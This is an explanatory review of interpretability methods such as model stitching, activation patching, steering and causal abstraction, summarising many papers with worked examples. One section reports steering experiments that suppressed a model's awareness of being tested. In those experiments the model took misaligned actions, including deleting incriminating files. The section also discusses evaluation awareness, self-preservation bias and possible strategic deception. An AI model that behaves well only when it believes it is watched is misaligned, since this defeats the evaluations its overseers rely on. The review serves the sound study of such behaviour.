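| Colour network | Digit network | Plain patches of colour | 100% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet network | Birdsong network | Photographs in ten classes | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Random patterns | ImageNet network | Noisy copies of 1,000 patterns | 100% | 76.1% |
| Network trained on stylised photographs | ImageNet network | Stylised photographs | 49.2% | 76.1% |

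### Why the joining layer succeeds

The joining layer learns from the correct labels, so it only has to map each group of activations to values that make the later layers give the right output, regardless of why the first network grouped those inputs together. Suppose the colour-sorter's hidden unit is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the shape-sorter's later layers output "square" when they receive 1 and "triangle" when they receive −1. If all the squares are red and all the triangles are blue, the joining layer can pass the number through unchanged. If the colours are swapped, it can multiply the number by −1.

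The same is true with more classes and more units. A linear map plus a constant can send ten cluster centres to any ten destinations, as long as no centre is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). Ten random points in a layer with hundreds of dimensions almost always meet this condition. The joining layers in these experiments were somewhat more restricted because they applied the same weights at every position in the image, but in most cases they still had enough freedom to do this.

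Two of Smith and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. In one, they joined a network to itself and trained the joining layer with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked in the later layers, where the network has already separated the digits well. In the other, they spread out the noisy copies of each random pattern, which made the groups harder to separate, and accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.0 per cent.

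The joining layer can also add ability of its own. When Smith and colleagues cut the digit network in two and rejoined it with such a layer, its accuracy rose from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent. Even a first network with random weights was enough to classify the colour patches perfectly.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Training may have failed to find a joining layer that would have worked, or the first network may be too poor at its task to separate the classes. Smith and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the failure with stylised photographs, because the network trained on them did not classify them especially well.

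The method also failed in Smith and colleagues' first experiment, which was closer to its normal use, where both networks have learned the same task. The plain patches and random patterns arguably go beyond that use, but the researchers used them only to rule out leaked information.

Another response is to stop training the joining layer on labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends fitting it directly to bring A's activations as close as possible to B's for the same inputs. The joining layer then has to reproduce B's representation, not just produce the right answer. But this doesn't help when the cues always agree, as with red squares and blue triangles, because the two sorters' activations already match.

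### Inputs that the first network cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that ordinary stitching tests only one direction, namely whether B's later layers can use A's activations. They add a backward requirement that B treat alike any inputs that A represents identically. If B treats these inputs differently, it relies on something that A ignores.

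The method works as follows:

1. Take a training image and record A's activations at the cut.
2. Start with an image of random noise and adjust it in 200 small steps until A's activations for it are almost the same as for the training image.
3. Repeat this for every training image, and train the joining layer on the new images. The target for each is what the complete network B does with it.
4. Test the combined network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its predictions agree with B's.

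The colour-sorter responds identically to red triangles and red squares, so either can stand in for a red square. But the shape-sorter answers "triangle" for a red triangle and "square" for a red square. The joining layer receives the same number, 1, for both, so it cannot match both targets, and its best output is halfway between them. The combined network then fails even on the original red squares, where ordinary stitching succeeded.

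Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on photographs in ten classes. They joined the second part of one network, B, to first parts from four networks: B itself, a network of the same design with different starting weights, one that had learned most of its representation without labels, and one trained to rely on coloured pixels that gave away the class. With ordinary stitching, all four combinations agreed closely with B when the cut was in the deeper layers. With the backward requirement, agreement fell faster the more the first network's training differed from B's, and for the pixel network it soon dropped to chance.

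The backward requirement also mostly stopped the joining layer from picking up cues that neither network had learned. Without it, when the researchers added pixels to the training images that gave away the class, the joining layer learned to use them.

They then re-examined an earlier finding about networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors. Ordinary stitching had suggested that these robust networks are similar to standard ones. Using the new method, they found clear differences between the two kinds, and pairs of robust networks scored as more similar than any other pairs.

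The repair depends on taking the targets from B. When the researchers used the correct labels instead, the pixel network still fooled the method, because the labels contain no information about what B does with the new images. The targets can be B's final outputs, its activations at the cut, or its activations in all the layers in between, but none was best for every design. In transformers, using B's final outputs generally gave the highest agreement but also let the joining layer use more of the unfamiliar cues.

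A low score can still have other causes. The version that used B's final outputs failed to rejoin one large transformer to itself, even though the joining layer only had to pass the activations through unchanged. An evaluator should check that the method can rejoin a network to itself before drawing any conclusion from a low score for two different networks. The new images also start as noise and may not resemble anything the networks see in ordinary use, so two networks might disagree about them and still handle real photographs in the same way. Networks that differed only in their starting weights also lost some agreement, so such a loss doesn't show that either network had learned a shortcut.

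Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they judged the method by whether its results matched their expectations. They had good reason for their expectations about the pixel network, because they had planted its cue, but less reason for those about the robust networks.

A high stitching score doesn't show that two networks rely on the same cue, because stitching discards the later layers of network A. Suppose A's early layers encode both shape and colour, but its later layers use only colour. Inputs that A's early layers represent identically then have the same shape, so the shape-sorter treats them alike and the stitch succeeds. The evaluator would conclude that the networks are compatible, even though A sorts by colour. Stitching in the other direction would reveal the difference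 here, because the shape-sorter represents red and blue squares identically and A's later layers need to tell them apart. But if both networks encode both cues at the cut, stitching can succeed in both directions even when the networks use different cues to produce their answers.

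## What can activation patching show about the reason for an answer?

When a network encodes both shape and colour, an evaluator can find out which one it uses to answer by changing its encoding of one and checking whether the answer changes. Activation patching makes this change by copying activations from one run of the network into another run.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the currency of the country where Mount Fuji is, and it answers "yen". If the question mentions the Taj Mahal instead, it answers "rupee". Patching takes three runs:

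1. In the clean run, the model answers the Mount Fuji question and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the contrasting run, the model answers the Taj Mahal question.
3. In the patched run, the model answers the Taj Mahal question again, but the researcher overwrites its activations at one layer and one word with those from the clean run. The later layers then continue as usual.

A common measure is the logit for "yen" minus the logit for "rupee". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the contrasting run and 2.5 in the patched run. The normalised effect is

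(patched − contrast) / (clean − contrast) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

The copied activations therefore recovered three-quarters of the gap between the two runs. An effect of 0 would mean that they made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that they fully restored the preference for "yen". Researchers usually repeat the test at every layer and word to find where the difference between the two questions affects the answer.

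### Restoring an answer and breaking it

That experiment tested whether patching could restore the clean answer. Researchers can also copy activations from the contrasting run into the clean run to see whether this changes the answer. If the logit difference is again 2.5, the formula still gives 0.75, but this is now the share of the gap that remains. The patch removed only a quarter of the preference for "yen", so researchers who work in this direction often report (clean − patched) / (clean − contrast), which is 0.25.

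Restoring tests whether the copied activations are sufficient for the answer when everything else comes from the contrasting run. Breaking tests whether they are necessary when everything else comes from the clean run. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two attention heads pass on information about the landmark. In a network where either head is enough to produce "yen", restoring one head brings the answer back, but breaking one doesn't change it. In a network that needs both heads, breaking one changes the answer, but restoring one doesn't bring it back.

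| Network | Logit difference after restoring one head | Logit difference after breaking one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 (fully restored) | 4 (nothing broken) |
| Both heads are needed | −2 (nothing restored) | −2 (fully broken) |

An evaluator who only tried to break the answer in the first network by patching one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither head matters. The same problem arises if one head normally produces the answer and the other takes over only when the first fails. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair in language models the hydra effect.

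Patching several components at once can expose a backup component, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that patching a single layer of their small transformer had only marginal effects. They suspected that the model combined several pathways, so they patched blocks of two layers and two neighbouring positions. Patching larger blocks makes effects easier to see but harder to locate. More than one set of components may also pass the same tests.

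### Telling reasoning from recall

A model could answer the Mount Fuji question in two steps, by working out that Mount Fuji is in Japan and then recalling Japan's currency. Or it could have learned to associate Mount Fuji directly with the yen. To tell these apart, a researcher can replace the model's activations that represent Japan with activations that represent India. The two-step model should change its answer to "rupee", while the other should still answer "yen".

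For this to work, the copied activations must carry the country without the answer. By the later layers, activations from the Taj Mahal currency question may already contain "rupee", in which case either model would switch its answer. A better source is a question about the *capital* of the country where the Taj Mahal is, because answering it also involves identifying India, but the answer is New Delhi.

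If the patched model answers "rupee", it has probably combined the copied country with its own question about currency, since neither original question has that answer. If it answers "New Delhi", the copied activations also contained the other question or its answer. If it still answers "yen", the model may recall the currency directly, but it is also possible that the researcher patched the wrong place or that a second path supplied Japan.

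Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, ran a related test on a small model trained from scratch. They invented 500 people and linked them by 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". The model learned the individual facts and two million of the 16 million possible four-step questions, such as who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of a given person. It then answered new four-step questions with 100 per cent accuracy, so it had not just memorised the answers to whole questions.

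The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations to identify the people along the chain. The probes could identify all of them only at the last position before the answer. This showed that the activations contained the information, but not that the model used it.

They then patched that position with activations from contrasting questions that changed only one person along the chain. Suppose Jennifer's instructor is Robert, and Robert's teacher is William. A contrasting question might go through Susan instead of Robert but still end at William. If the researchers copy in the activations for Susan, a model that works step by step will look up Susan's teacher, who may not be William. A model that has already computed William as the answer should be unaffected, because both questions have the same answer.

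The results suggested that the model worked step by step. Changing the first person reduced the probability of the right answer mainly in the first layer, and changing the second did so mainly in the second and third layers. Changing later people had its effect in still deeper layers. But Yao and colleagues measured only how much the right answer's probability fell. It would fall in the same way whether the model switched to Susan's teacher or to a random name, and only a switch to Susan's teacher would confirm that the model had used the copied person as expected.

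### Different orders and redundant paths

Models that learn from ordinary text may not work through the steps of a question in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on questions of up to four steps. They copied activations into a separate prompt that made the model describe what the activations encoded. On two-step questions, the intermediate entity became readable before the answer, as expected if the models work in order. On four-step questions, however, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity, at layer 5.6.

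An answer may be readable in early layers before the model uses it. Liu and colleagues propose that the models first recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that later layers select among them. If so, a model could draw on both the chain and a direct association for the same question, and classifying its answer as only reasoning or only recall would be misleading.

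Liu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers had removed the models' knowledge of the first step. This could happen because the models never used that step, or because they had a redundant path to the answer. If a model still gives the same answer after an intervention like this, that is therefore weak evidence that it recalled the answer directly.

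Liu and colleagues tested which activations mattered by using random noise instead of a contrasting question. They added noise to the model's encoding of the subject, then copied the noisy activations into the clean run one position at a time. This can show that a position matters, but the noise doesn't represent another entity, so it doesn't predict a new answer. It may also produce network states that no ordinary text would.

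Patching from a real question reduces this problem but does not remove it. After someone copies the activation for India into the Mount Fuji question, one position represents India while others still represent Japan. The network may never enter this mixed state on its own, and may handle it differently from ordinary questions. The result is more convincing if patching between many contrasting questions produces the answers that the proposed mechanism predicts.

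### How the contrasting input changes the result

Patching can detect only what differs between the two runs. If both questions were about mountains in Japan, copying the activations that represent the country from one run to the other would have no effect, however much the model relied on them. Lin and colleagues used this property to find out what information their model's activations carried.

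They trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 on short chains of addition and subtraction, with numbers that wrap round at 23. One problem set a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 and c = 1 + d, and asked for c. The model had to answer at once, without writing out the steps. In this example d is 15, so c is 16. The researchers compared two kinds of contrasting problem:

- With a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, the numbers change but d is still 15.
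- With a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4, d changes to 9.

If the model works step by step, it needs only the value of d after the second step. Activations from the first contrasting problem should do little harm after that point, while those from the second should do more. The researchers saw this pattern in a model trained on problems with the steps in order. The effects also moved into deeper layers as the calculation progressed. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to anything before the current step, it could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once it could attend to the previous step as well.

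For this test, Lin and colleagues measured how much the logit of the right answer fell, as a share of its value in the clean run. They could not use the logit difference because both versions with d = 15 have the same right answer. On problems where they could use both measures, the maps looked much the same.

The model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99 per cent of problems with six steps and nearly 90 per cent with seven, although it had trained on no more than five. Its success may depend on the steps always coming in order, which let the model use the latest result each time without keeping track of which variable was which.

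### A shortcut in mental arithmetic

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of steps in the training data, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40 per cent. The failures depended on whether the problem subtracted a variable. With a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, a model can ignore the variables and get the correct answer by calculating 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second step is b = 3 − a, this no longer works, because the model has to subtract the whole value of a.

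On five-step problems in their original order, the model got 92 per cent right when no step subtracted a variable, 20 per cent when one step did and at most 5 per cent when more did. This pattern suggests that the model used a shortcut, chaining the numbers together. A model that worked step by step should subtract variables about as well as it subtracts numbers, and the model trained on ordered problems nearly did.

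The researchers then used patching to look for the shortcut. They changed the first number in three-step problems and copied activations one layer and one position at a time. When the second step added a variable or subtracted a number from it, patching had an effect only at the positions of the numbers and the output. When the step subtracted the variable, patching at the variable's position also had an effect. The network therefore seemed to use the variable's value only when the calculation required it.

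The evidence is less direct than it appears, because the shuffled model was too inaccurate to patch usefully, so Lin and colleagues used a larger model that had first trained on ordinary text. On five-step problems with the steps in order, this model got 97 per cent right when three of the four possible steps subtracted a variable, but only 5 per cent when all four did. A model that always chained the numbers would have failed with far fewer of these subtractions. The larger model seems to have used different methods on different problems, so an evaluator who patched only the easy ones would have missed its ability to use a variable's value.

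Larger models from 2024 made similar errors when the researchers told them to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent when two steps subtracted a variable. It scored higher on nine-step problems with no such subtraction, so the number of steps alone does not explain the errors. Lin and colleagues did not patch these models, so the evidence that they chained numbers comes only from their answers.

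### When a model encodes a fact but may not use it

A probe can read information that does not affect the answer, like the colour signal in the shape network with an unused colour unit. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used patching to look for such cases in questions with an unstated requirement. In one example, someone wants to wash their car at a nearby car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. Most leading models suggested walking, even though the car has to be there.

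The researchers built 100 scenarios, each with several versions. In the original, a requirement applies but the question doesn't mention it. In another, the requirement no longer applies, and in a third, the question states it. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, were almost equally accurate on the original version.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the requirement applies but is unstated | 76.2% | 76.5% |
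| Accuracy when the requirement does not apply | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy when the question states the requirement | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy of a probe for whether the requirement applies | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Change in preference after patching | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |

In the patching test, Li and colleagues copied the activations at the final position of the question that stated the requirement into the same position in the original question, at the layer where the probe worked best. They then measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer over the tempting wrong one, using the natural logarithm of the probability ratio, in nats. In Qwen3-14B, the preference rose from 1.40 to 7.78 nats, so the odds of the right answer over the wrong one increased about 590 times. In GPT-OSS-20B, the preference hardly changed.

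Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B encodes the requirement but fails to use it in its decision. The patching result is good evidence that the models differ at the places tested, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. GPT-OSS-20B got 94.1 per cent of questions right when they stated the requirement, so information about the requirement must have reached the answer in those runs. It may have travelled through another layer or position, or entered while the model was writing its response. The researchers acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed where patching one failed.

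The successful patch in Qwen3-14B can also be explained in more than one way, because it copied everything at that position, which could have included the answer as well as the requirement. To test this, the researchers copied the same activations into questions where the requirement no longer applied. The preference in those questions moved by only −0.84 nats. If the activations had simply carried the answer, they should have shifted the preference strongly towards it there too. But a copied requirement might also have shifted it, so the small change does not settle what the activations contained.

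The probes also leave some doubt, because they learned to separate questions where the requirement applied from questions where it did not, and they might have picked up some other difference in wording. In both models, the strength of the probe's reading correlated only weakly with the preference for the right answer, at 0.13 in Qwen3-14B and 0.22 in GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation was weaker in Qwen3-14B, although patching affected that model far more. Copying only one direction within the activations would narrow the intervention, but a direction found by training can produce misleading effects of its own.

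### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Researchers have also intervened on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, to see whether good behaviour depends on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

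In 2025, Anthropic tried to remove this recognition from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an intervention called steering, which is related to patching but adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run:

new activations = old activations + λ × direction

The number λ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses whatever the direction represents. To get one direction, the researchers took the model's activations on a sentence describing the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and subtracted its activations on a sentence describing an ordinary conversation. They used four such directions and ten features from the model's activations, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They suppressed one direction at a time, at every position in the text.

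The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Two other tests covered financial crime and research sabotage.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
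| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any strong disturbance might have made the model behave worse. To check this, the researchers suppressed ten random features in the invented scenarios, at the same strength as the other features. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but took no misaligned actions. Good behaviour in these scenarios therefore seems to depend partly on recognising the test, or on something else the researchers suppressed along with that recognition.

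In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When researchers suppressed the testing direction, it deleted them. This suggests that a model's recognition of a test can affect its behaviour even when its output doesn't mention one. But the steered model showed no reasoning about the deletion, which was unusual for misaligned responses in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

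The figure of 8–9 per cent is the highest rate across all the directions, most of which gave between 0 and 5 per cent. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength by hand to produce the largest visible effects without too many garbled responses. Steering at that strength may put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave there.

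Anthropic examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to see whether the features influenced behaviour without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, feature activity predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. The features may therefore influence ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of its variation.

Most good behaviour persisted under suppression. On the invented scenarios, even the highest rate of misaligned actions stayed below the rate of about 11 per cent for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering. Anthropic adds that the model's behaviour could depend on evaluation awareness without strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The intervention cannot show whether strategic deception or such a reminder explains the dependence.

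### What steering may change or miss

A direction may represent more than its name suggests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to scheming raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). An evaluator who had tried only the scheming features might have taken the result as evidence that scheming in particular causes evaluation awareness.

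Different forms of evaluation awareness can also affect behaviour differently. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied what Qwen3-32B wrote before responding to requests in FORTRESS, a set of prompts for testing models. Sometimes it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply in the first case, whatever steering the researchers applied. Steering that halves how often a model mentions being tested could therefore leave its mentions of safety tests unchanged.

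A lack of change can be just as ambiguous. In one experiment from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation score almost unchanged. Increasing awareness lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, so awareness could affect the behaviour. But words associated with awareness appeared in only 0.8 per cent of the original responses, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The result does not show what suppressing awareness would do in a model that often recognises tests.

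Steering may also fail to remove the awareness it targets. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that outputs a special marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation, which lets researchers check directly whether an intervention worked. Stating in the instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every set of prompts. Steering with directions in the activations worked less well. If behaviour stays good after steering, an evaluator needs separate evidence that the model no longer recognised the test.

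Anthropic also used suppression in its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, describes a lighter check that measured awareness without suppressing it. Probes could distinguish fully invented scenarios from real use, but not scenarios that the researchers had built from real sessions. When the researchers asked the model how likely each transcript was to be a test, its ratings separated these scenarios from real use better than the probes did. Building tests from real sessions can therefore make them harder to recognise, but some high-stakes situations may have no real session to start from.

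## Can causal abstraction confirm which algorithm a network runs?

Patching is most informative when someone has predicted the new answer in advance, as with "rupee" in the Mount Fuji question. Causal abstraction applies this idea to a complete algorithm. Researchers write down the algorithm they think a network runs, work out what it predicts for many different patches, and count how often the network behaves as predicted. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory behind the method, which has five steps:

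1. Write the algorithm as a causal graph. The graph has variables for the inputs, the intermediate results and the output, and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones.
2. Map each intermediate variable to a part of the network, such as a group of units. The parts must not overlap, and some units may belong to none of them.
3. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one intermediate variable the value it has on the source. Note the output.
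4. Do the same in the network, by patching the matching part with its activations from the source run.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. Evidence beyond that accuracy comes from pairs in which the swap should change the answer.

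Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. Suppose the base is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, so only one pair matches and the answer is "false". If the first pair in the source doesn't match, swapping in the source's result for that pair should change the answer to "true". The researchers built a small network by hand to run this algorithm and checked every possible swap. There were 6,561 combinations of base and source, and 531,441 when each intermediate result came from its own source. The network gave the predicted answer every time, as it should when the mechanism is known and the mapping is right.

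### Two ways to add three numbers

Suppose one program adds a, b and c by computing a + b first, and another computes b + c first. They always give the same total, so no output test can tell them apart. An interchange intervention can, by replacing an intermediate value in a run on one input (the base) with the value from a run on another (the source). With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), replacing a + b in the first program gives 9 + 3 = 12, and replacing b + c in the second gives 1 + 14 = 15.

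Researchers don't know in advance what a group of units in a network holds. If they copy its activations and the output is 12, the group may hold a + b, but it may also hold c alone, because 1 + 2 + 9 is also 12. The table gives the predicted output for every possibility, with the same base and three different sources.

| What the copied part holds | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
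|---|---|---|---|
| None of the numbers | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| c | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 18 | 15 | 13 |

A test can distinguish two hypotheses only where their predictions differ. The two programs make the same predictions when the source is (4, 5, 6), but different predictions in every row when it is (2, 4, 7). If most of the tested pairs have sources like (4, 5, 6), a high IIA for one algorithm is weak evidence against a rival. Researchers therefore need to work out the rival's predictions too and choose pairs on which the two algorithms disagree.

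Even a perfect IIA on well-chosen pairs may reveal little if the hypothesis fits many algorithms. Any network that adds correctly must hold the total somewhere before it answers, so the hypothesis "this part holds a + b + c" will succeed near the output whichever numbers the network added first.

### Variables spread across units

A network might not store each variable in its own units. Suppose a layer has two units, one equal to shape plus colour and the other to shape minus colour, where square and red count as 1 and triangle and blue count as −1. A red square gives the activations (2, 0) and a blue triangle gives (−2, 0). Copying the first unit from the blue triangle into the run on the red square changes both shape and colour, and copying the second unit changes nothing.

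Researchers can instead copy activations along a direction that combines the units. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

new = base + (v · source − v · base) v

When v is halfway between the two units, the red square's activations become (0, −2), which is this network's code for a red triangle.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. Researchers decide how many dimensions the variable should occupy and start with a rotation of the layer's activations. They swap values in the rotated dimensions, compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The network's weights stay fixed. Finally, they measure IIA on new pairs. Limiting the map to a rotation matters because an unrestricted map could make almost any algorithm fit.

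*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many dimensions to use, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, report an IIA of around 85 per cent for Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those used in training. The proposed algorithm therefore predicted the results of most swaps, but was wrong about roughly one in seven.

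A perfect score can also fail to identify the mechanism. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments for two variables, one recording whether two objects were equal and the other whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". Closer analysis showed that the entailment variable broke down into separate codes for the individual words. Copying those codes also copies the relation between the words, just as copying a and b also copies a + b. The equality variable didn't break down in this way, which is better evidence that the network had already computed equality.

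### The adding programs in a real network

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied the three-number problem in GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes, then used DAS at each of its 12 layers to look for each number, each partial sum and the total.

Up to layer 4, they could find all three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than either of the other partial sums, which makes sense for a model that reads from left to right and can add the first two numbers before it reaches the third. But only the total had a perfect IIA. It had this at every layer, even where the model had added nothing, because a large enough part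 of an early layer carries all three numbers.

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of, say, 70 per cent would mean that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is a misleading description that happens to predict the results of many swaps. They suggest that the model processes different inputs differently, so they assign each algorithm only to inputs on which it predicts the results of swaps well, and assign the rest to the trivial hypothesis about the total. On a second task, with 64 logic problems, no single hypothesis achieved a perfect IIA on more than about half the inputs, but one combination did so on 88 per cent.

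This is more informative than an average over all inputs, but the procedure groups inputs by which hypothesis has already succeeded on them. A rule that predicted which method the model uses on each input would be stronger evidence that it uses several.

### Exchanging information between two networks

DAS compares a network with an algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) adapts it to compare two networks directly. Each network gets its own rotation, which gathers the information that controls its behaviour into a few dimensions. A swap copies those dimensions from one network into the other, and succeeds if the receiving network then behaves as expected from the copied information. Training includes swaps in both directions and within each network, and the reported IIA is from the worst direction.

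Unlike ordinary stitching, Model Alignment Search leaves the receiving network's other activations in place and discourages the use of information that the first network ignores. In Grant's tests, stitching worked almost perfectly even when the joining layer could pass on only two dimensions, while the two-way swaps needed at least four to transfer the behaviour.

The main test used a counting task in which a network reads up to 20 symbols and a signal to begin, then has to output one response per symbol and stop. Grant trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update a running state after each symbol, and two-layer transformers to over 99.99 per cent accuracy. Their hidden states appeared similar under RSA and CKA, but swaps between the two kinds of network had a low IIA.

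Earlier research explains why. The transformer recomputes the count at each step from the sequence so far, so replacing one of its hidden states doesn't replace the count it will use next. A GRU has only its running state to count from. Both networks count correctly, but the correlational scores didn't detect this difference in how they do it.

RSA also erred in the opposite direction. It gave a low score to the input layers of two GRUs that differed only in their starting weights, even though swaps worked well. The type of correlation was partly responsible, since using a different one raised the score to nearly its maximum.

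The method can also test one variable at a time. Grant trained some GRUs to output the count rounded to a multiple of 3, and others to output its remainder after division by 4. DAS found a count in each, but the count transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. So two networks can both keep a count but encode it differently.

In a more practical test, Grant fine-tuned copies of a small DeepSeek model on either toxic or harmless text. Information transferred better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a harmless one. For the harmless models, however, the type of partner made no significant difference, so the method is not yet a reliable test for toxicity.

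A successful swap shows that two networks use the copied information in the same way from that point on, but not that they computed it in the same way. For example, the two adding programs could exchange their totals perfectly even though they compute them differently. A swap may also fail because of where researchers copied from. The transformer's count might transfer if they also copied the states at every earlier position.

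### Directions the network does not normally use

DAS selects a direction for producing the predicted outputs, whether or not the network itself uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x, and x reaches it only through the third unit. The first unit also carries x but is *disconnected*, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

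Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and someone copies activations along the direction halfway between the first two units. The source exceeds the base by 4 in the first unit, and the two are equal in the second. The patch adds half this difference to each unit, changing the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the source's input. The same happens with every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100 per cent and testing on new pairs would not reveal the problem. Someone who relied on this result would correctly conclude that the network copies its input but misidentify where it does so.

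Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2. They used unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". One way to solve the task is to record whether the repeated name came first or second, and choose the other name. Earlier work had found that the MLP layers contributed little, but the researchers still used DAS to find a direction in one of them that seemed to hold the repeated name's position. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased it.

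They also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream that they considered genuine. Its role matched earlier findings about the circuit, and their own further experiments supported it. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, but that most MLP layers between two communicating components probably contain a misleading direction.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about the network that a good method should be able to find, and they make three more specific objections.

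The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that the next weights ignore and checks whether the effect shrinks. In the three-unit network, Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the genuine route. The output with base 1 and source 5 fell from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject that unit. Their calculation leaves out a step in Makelov and colleagues' code that stretches the remaining part back to length 1. With that step, the output is 5 again, but it is also 5 for the misleading direction. Either way, the test fails to separate the two in this network. It may do better in a real MLP layer, which has many outputs instead of one.

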